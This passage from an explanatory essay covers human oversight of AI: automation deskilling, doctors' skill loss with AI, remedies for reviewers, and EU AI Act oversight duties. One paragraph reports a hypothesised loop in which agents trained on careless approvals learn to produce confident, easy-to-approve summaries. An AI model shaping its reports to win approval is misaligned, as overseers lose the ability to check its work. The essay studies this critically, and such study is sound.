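Training also wears off if the job gives people no chance to practise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factory control rooms and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, but ask the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. By then the operator has had little practice, and the situation is likely to be unusual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. She also pointed out that later operators of such systems would lack the manual experience from which the first operators had learned their skills.

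Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend this argument to AI agents. They say that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who approve an agent's work stop practising the skills they need to judge it and lose track of what the agent is doing, so their approvals become less careful. If developers then use those approvals to train the next version of the agent, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which makes careful review even less likely.

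Each step is plausible, but little evidence supports the whole chain. Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, and some of it measures brain activity or relies on workers' own reports. They present the step in which weak approvals train a worse agent as a possibility.

More direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four centres in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The doctors were also working alongside the AI rather than approving its finished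 reports.

Checking can also build skill, as it did for the unaided workers in Google DeepMind's fact-checking trial, who had to search for evidence and reach their own verdicts. Someone who approves a finished answer may do neither. Whether oversight weakens a reviewer's skills probably depends on how much of the original task the reviewer still does.

The obvious remedy is to have reviewers do some of the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control briefly each shift, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI. A labeler who did one table in 20 from scratch would do 5% of her tables more slowly, but the company would get a steady supply of independent answers to compare with the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest breaks, rotating people between tasks, dropping volume targets, and keeping anyone who benefits from an approval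 away from the decision. They took these ideas from earlier research in other fields, and nobody has yet tested the full set on people who oversee agents.

Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, distinguishes reviewers who have too much to verify from those who have too little to do. The same person can have both problems on the same day, but each needs a different remedy. As an example of the first, he cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers, in which those who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. Overloaded reviewers need fewer outputs to check. A compliance officer who waves through one harmless transaction after another needs more demanding work, and longer breaks would do little for her.

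### What EU law asks of employers

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Under Article 14, the system's design must let those people understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

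These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A more general duty to make sure staff know enough about the AI they use took effect in February 2025.

Hallsworth complains that the Act doesn't address whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation they need. Article 26 does cover skills, but the complaint is fair about attention and motivation. The Act also requires overseers to have authority, so an employer who gives a reviewer no power to reject an output would be in breach. But it doesn't limit how many outputs she has to review in an hour or require anyone to measure how many errors she catches. An employer could train her, let her reject outputs and still give her only 15 seconds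 for each decision. Regulators and courts would then have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.
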